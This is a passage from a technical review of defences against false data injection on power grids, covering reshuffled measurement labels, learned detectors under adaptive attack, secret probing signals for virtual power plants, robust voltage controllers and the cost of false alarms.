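A moving target defence regularly changes parts of a system so that what an attacker has learned goes out of date. Some versions slightly alter the electrical properties of power lines, which makes the attacker's model of the grid wrong. The defence in *ROAM* (Haider, Mali and colleagues, 2026) changes the labels on the readings instead.

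In their system, a data concentrator, a computer that gathers readings from many phasor measurement units, shuffles the units' identity numbers before sending the readings on. The control centre can undo the shuffle, but an attacker who tampers with what appears to be unit 12 will probably alter another unit's reading. The shuffle therefore scatters false readings that the attacker had matched to one another, and the standard test is good at catching scattered errors.

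A reinforcement-learning agent keeps deciding how many units to shuffle, which ones, and how the control centre should undo the shuffle. Undoing it takes less than 2 milliseconds if the control centre uses a secret key that it shares with the concentrator. Without a key, the control centre can match the readings to its predictions of what each unit should report, which takes about 90 milliseconds.

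Haider and colleagues first ran a fixed test with 500 attack scenarios that were not used to train the agent. They count a false reading as stealthy if it reaches its intended destination and escapes detection. Between 1.7 and 2.9 percent of the attacks were stealthy on networks of 14, 57 and 118 nodes, compared with about 31 percent on the 14-node network with no defence.

In the adaptive test that followed, the attacker was a second learning agent that could see the grid's state and the defender's most recent settings, and the two agents took turns training against each other. Stealthy attacks stayed below 2.6 percent and detection above 92 percent. A defender trained with a different learning algorithm did somewhat worse on the smallest network, with stealthy attacks at 4.3 percent and detection at 89 percent, so the result depends partly on how the defender learns.

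This defence did better against an attacker that learns than any other in this group of studies, but its headline figure of 2.6 percent understates how many false readings went undetected. On the smallest network, about 7.5 percent of false readings, or roughly one in 13, escaped detection. Haider and colleagues get the lower figure by multiplying this by the share of false readings that reached their intended place, about 34 percent. Most of the undetected readings landed in the wrong place.

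The learning attacker also distorted the control centre's view of the grid more. The average error in the targeted readings was 38 percent on the smallest network, compared with 15 percent in the fixed test. On the largest network it was 21 percent compared with 5, though this varied a lot between runs. Haider and colleagues put the worst increase at 2.6 times, but it is about four times in their figures for the largest network. Operators would usually get an alarm, but they could not rely on the affected readings until they had identified the false ones.

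The defence depends on a secure channel for the key, and Haider and colleagues assume that the attacker can't break into it. On the 14-node network, they examined a stolen key, but only for an older scheme that relies on the key alone.

| Share of units shuffled | Stealthy attacks, key safe | Stealthy attacks, key stolen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 31% |
| 20% | 13% | 46% |
| 40% | 5% | 29% |
| 60% | 3% | 18% |
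| 100% | 1% | 6% |

When the attacker had stolen the key and only a fifth of the units were shuffled, the grid did worse than with no defence, because the control centre sometimes put false readings back where the attacker wanted them when it undid the shuffle. Combining the key with the prediction method should limit this, since only some of the readings would then depend on the key, but Haider and colleagues have left measuring the effect to future work. In the tests their agent shuffled 70 to 75 percent of the units, well away from the worst setting, and a utility that adopts the method should stay in that range.

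Shuffling may add little for a utility that already has a secure channel and shared keys. Authentication codes would use the same kind of key to reject altered readings, whereas shuffling only scatters them. Shuffling makes most sense alongside authentication codes, or where a utility can't add codes to the readings themselves.

ROAM is the only one of these systems tested with physical grid equipment. In a laboratory, Haider and colleagues connected it to a real-time simulation of the 118-node network, with one physical phasor measurement unit and 18 virtual ones. Detection reached 83 percent by the end of the session, about ten percentage points lower than in the purely simulated tests. The system neutralised 290 of 342 sets of altered readings. The attack targeted several units at once, but they do not describe it as adaptive, so the evidence on learning attackers still comes from simulation.

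### Detectors that learn from examples

Many researchers train detectors on examples of normal and attacked data. Hoque and colleagues tested this kind of detector on a simulated 14-node network, using a score from 0 to 1 that combines missed attacks and false alarms. The detector scored 0.97 against fixed attacks. The score fell to 0.33 when the attacker could adapt its false data to the detector while keeping to physically possible states of the grid. With equal numbers of normal and attacked readings, a detector that labeled every reading normal would score about the same.

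Retraining helped only partly. In a version of the test where the attacker exploited unmetered lines, the detector caught 26 percent of the false data. After Hoque and colleagues retrained it on such attacks, it caught 53 percent, but its score on ordinary data fell from 0.89 to 0.84. On a public set of recorded data, they also tried adding random noise to the detector's inputs and taking a majority vote over many tries. This raised the score under an adaptive attack from 0.67 to 0.80, but it also raised the false-alarm rate to 9.1 percent.

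Even scores from fixed tests are often too high because of how researchers split their data. Grid readings taken half a second apart are nearly identical, so if researchers shuffle the readings before splitting them into training and test sets, the test set contains near-copies of the training readings. On the recorded data, the detector scored 0.96 with shuffling. When it was trained on earlier readings and tested on later ones, it averaged 0.88, and in one strict split it scored 0.80.

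Hoque and colleagues compared five types of model, and all lost between 0.05 and 0.12 in this way. The four best scored within 0.03 of one another in the stricter test, so how the data was divided mattered more than which of the four was used. The stricter scores may still be too high, because each type of attack came from a separate recording, and a detector could learn to recognise the recording rather than the attack.

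A detector can also fail even when the attacker does not adapt, because the attack is new to it. Liu, Wu and Liu trained three detectors on false data calculated in the traditional way, and all three scored at least 0.96 on other data of that kind. On the six sets of machine-generated data, one detector scored zero every time, and none scored above 0.69.

Hoque and colleagues argue that what a detector can observe, rather than the type of model it uses, usually limits what it can catch. In tests on recorded traffic from real and virtual substations, a detector that read only message headers, which contain the sender, timing and type of each message, caught 87 to 98 percent of attacks that disrupted the flow of messages. It caught only 11 to 35 percent of attacks that changed values, because headers do not contain the values. In the 14-node simulation, even a detector with both the traffic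 and the residuals flagged only about 6 percent of false data that fitted the physics of the grid, the same as its false-alarm rate.

This result strengthens the case for securing meters, because a trustworthy extra reading adds information that no amount of training can. The history of the estimates also provides some extra information. The physics of power flow links the nodes, so the grid's normal states vary in only a few ways. In the 14-node simulation, this held even when demand at each node rose and fell at its own pace. Hoque and colleagues built a test that flags estimates outside this pattern and compared it with one that flags departures from a short-term forecast.

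In the main trials on the 14-node network, the pattern test caught every attack, while the forecast test caught only 10 percent at the hardest setting. On the 118-node network at the hardest setting, the pattern test caught 48 percent and the forecast test 14 percent. The pattern test also raised fewer false alarms there, on 1 percent of normal sequences against 7 percent for the forecast test. These trials used fixed attacks. For attackers that adapt to the pattern test, Hoque and colleagues offer only a calculation, which suggests they would have limited room to evade it.

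### Secret signals from a virtual power plant

A virtual power plant runs many small devices, such as rooftop solar panels and home batteries, as if they were one power station. Its operator usually has no map of the local network and so can't run state estimation. *Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning based Topology-Agnostic Defense for Virtual Power Plants* (Algikar, Fenu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that works without a map. The operator makes small secret changes to the output of some devices and checks whether the voltage at other devices responds as expected. If the response is missing or distorted, someone may have tampered with the readings or commands, or blocked messages.

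A learning agent chooses the size of the changes, guided by a game-theoretic calculation of how different kinds of attacker would respond to each choice. During training, the changes shrank to about a tenth of their original size with no loss of detection. This matters because every change slightly disturbs customers' voltage.

Algikar and colleagues simulated two local networks, one with 13 nodes and 7 devices and the other with 123 nodes and 62 devices. In their "adaptive" test, the attackers' aggressiveness and stealth changed over time. This is a milder test than an attacker that learns to counter the defence's secret signals. They leave that case, and attackers who coordinate many devices, to future work. The learned defence scored 0.65 on the smaller network and 0.70 on the larger one for correctly naming the type of attack. Secret signals of random size, with no learning, scored 0.61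 and 0.50. The difference on the smaller network is well within the variation between runs, so learning clearly helped only on the larger one.

The scores did not fall when Algikar and colleagues rewired the networks after training, which is encouraging for an operator without a map of the network. All the tests were simulations. The operator chooses the false-alarm rate in advance, but the researchers do not report the rate that the complete system produced.

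### Controllers that cope without detecting anything

Some researchers aim to keep the grid within limits even when false readings go undetected. In *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, Chung and Zhang (2026) trained a reinforcement-learning agent to manage voltage on a simulated local network of 123 nodes by controlling solar inverters, batteries, transformers and capacitor banks. During training, they sometimes gave the agent false voltage readings calculated to mislead it as much as possible, a method called adversarial training.

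An agent without adversarial training allowed 5,437 voltage violations in 50 simulated days under the strongest attack, while the adversarially trained agent allowed none. A third agent, trained against a simpler attack, allowed none under that attack but 257 under the strongest one. Adversarial training seems to protect against attacks as strong as those used in training, but gives little protection against stronger ones.

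These attacks used full access to the controller's inner workings, which makes the test harder than one with attacks prepared in advance. However, the false readings could differ from the true ones only by a limited amount, and the attack method was the same in training and testing. The comparison also somewhat favors the new agent, because the ordinary agent had not learned its job very well. It allowed 650 violations even without an attack, so part of the improvement may come from better training.

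*Real-Time Defense Against Coordinated Cyber-Physical Attacks* (Khamaneh, Wu and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who has taken over power plants. Its learned controller used large batteries to bring voltages and line flows back within limits in all 500 test scenarios, on simulated networks of 30 and 57 nodes with up to four generators compromised. Each decision took 0.21 milliseconds, and the average cost differed from that of the benchmark calculation by 2 to 5 percent.

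The controller assumes that somebody has already observed the attack, so it can't replace a detector, and false readings could mislead it unless something else catches them. It also assumes four or five batteries of 1,000 megawatt-hours each. At the stated power of 30 to 80 MW, each could run for 12 to 33 hours, far longer than most grid batteries today. Khamaneh and colleagues calculated the worst attack for each state of the grid, but for a grid without the batteries. The attacker does not take the defence into account, so this is closer to a demanding fixed test than to an adaptive one.

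Both controllers ran only in simulation. A controller that copes with false readings raises no alarm, so a utility that relied on one would still need another way to find the intruder.

### What false alarms cost

A defence that works against an adaptive attacker is of little use if false alarms lead staff to ignore it. The published false-alarm rates are hard to compare, because each uses a different unit of time or data, and two of the studies give no measured rate.

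| Defence | Hardest test | Result in that test | False alarms | Outside simulation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enough secured meters | None needed, if the meters are secure | No large false change can agree with all the readings | Those of the standard test | Not applicable |
| Test for too-small residuals | Fixed attacks | 89–99% caught; 70–88% with irregular meter errors | About 4% of estimates | No |
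| ROAM | Learning attacker | Over 92% detected, with larger errors in the estimate | Not reported | Laboratory, without the learning attacker |
| Detectors trained on examples | Adaptive attacker | Score fell from 0.97 to 0.33 | 2.4% of two-minute windows on recorded traffic; 9.1% of half-second windows with added noise | Recorded data, but not for this test |
| Secret signals | Attackers whose profile shifts | Score of 0.65–0.70 | Set in advance; measured rate not reported | No |
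| Adversarially trained voltage control | Attacker with full access to the controller and limited false readings | No voltage violations | Raises no alarms | No |
| Battery control | Worst attack on a grid without the batteries | Within limits in all 500 scenarios | Raises no alarms | No |

A control centre that runs its estimator every five minutes, or 288 times a day, would get 11 or 12 false alarms daily at a false-alarm rate of 4 percent. The traffic detector's 2.4 percent rate applies to two-minute windows, which gives about 17 false alarms a day. Hoque and colleagues warn that this could tire out the staff of a real control room. The 9.1 percent rate applies to half-second windows, so continuous use would produce a false alarm about every five and a half seconds.

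Real attacks are also rare. If a utility faced one a year, a test with a 4 percent false-alarm rate would raise about 4,200 false alarms for each real attack. Before the 2003 blackout, FirstEnergy's operator dismissed a correct warning from a neighbouring utility. Staff who had already dealt with ten false alarms that day would be even more likely to dismiss a correct one.

A utility could cut the number of false alarms it acts on by responding only when three estimates in a row set off the alarm. If false alarms were independent, three in a row would occur about once every 54 days. In practice they probably cluster, for example when a meter drifts or the network map is out of date, so three in a row would occur more often than that. A test that catches 99 percent of false readings would catch 97 percent of attacks that lasted for all three estimates, but one that catches 89 percent would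 catch only 70 percent. Waiting for the third estimate would also delay the response by ten minutes.

It may be better to keep the sensitive test and make each alarm easy to check. Software could compare the flagged readings with a secured meter or a neighbouring utility's figures, much as the European operators eventually did by hand in January 2019. Staff would then see only the alarms that remained unexplained.
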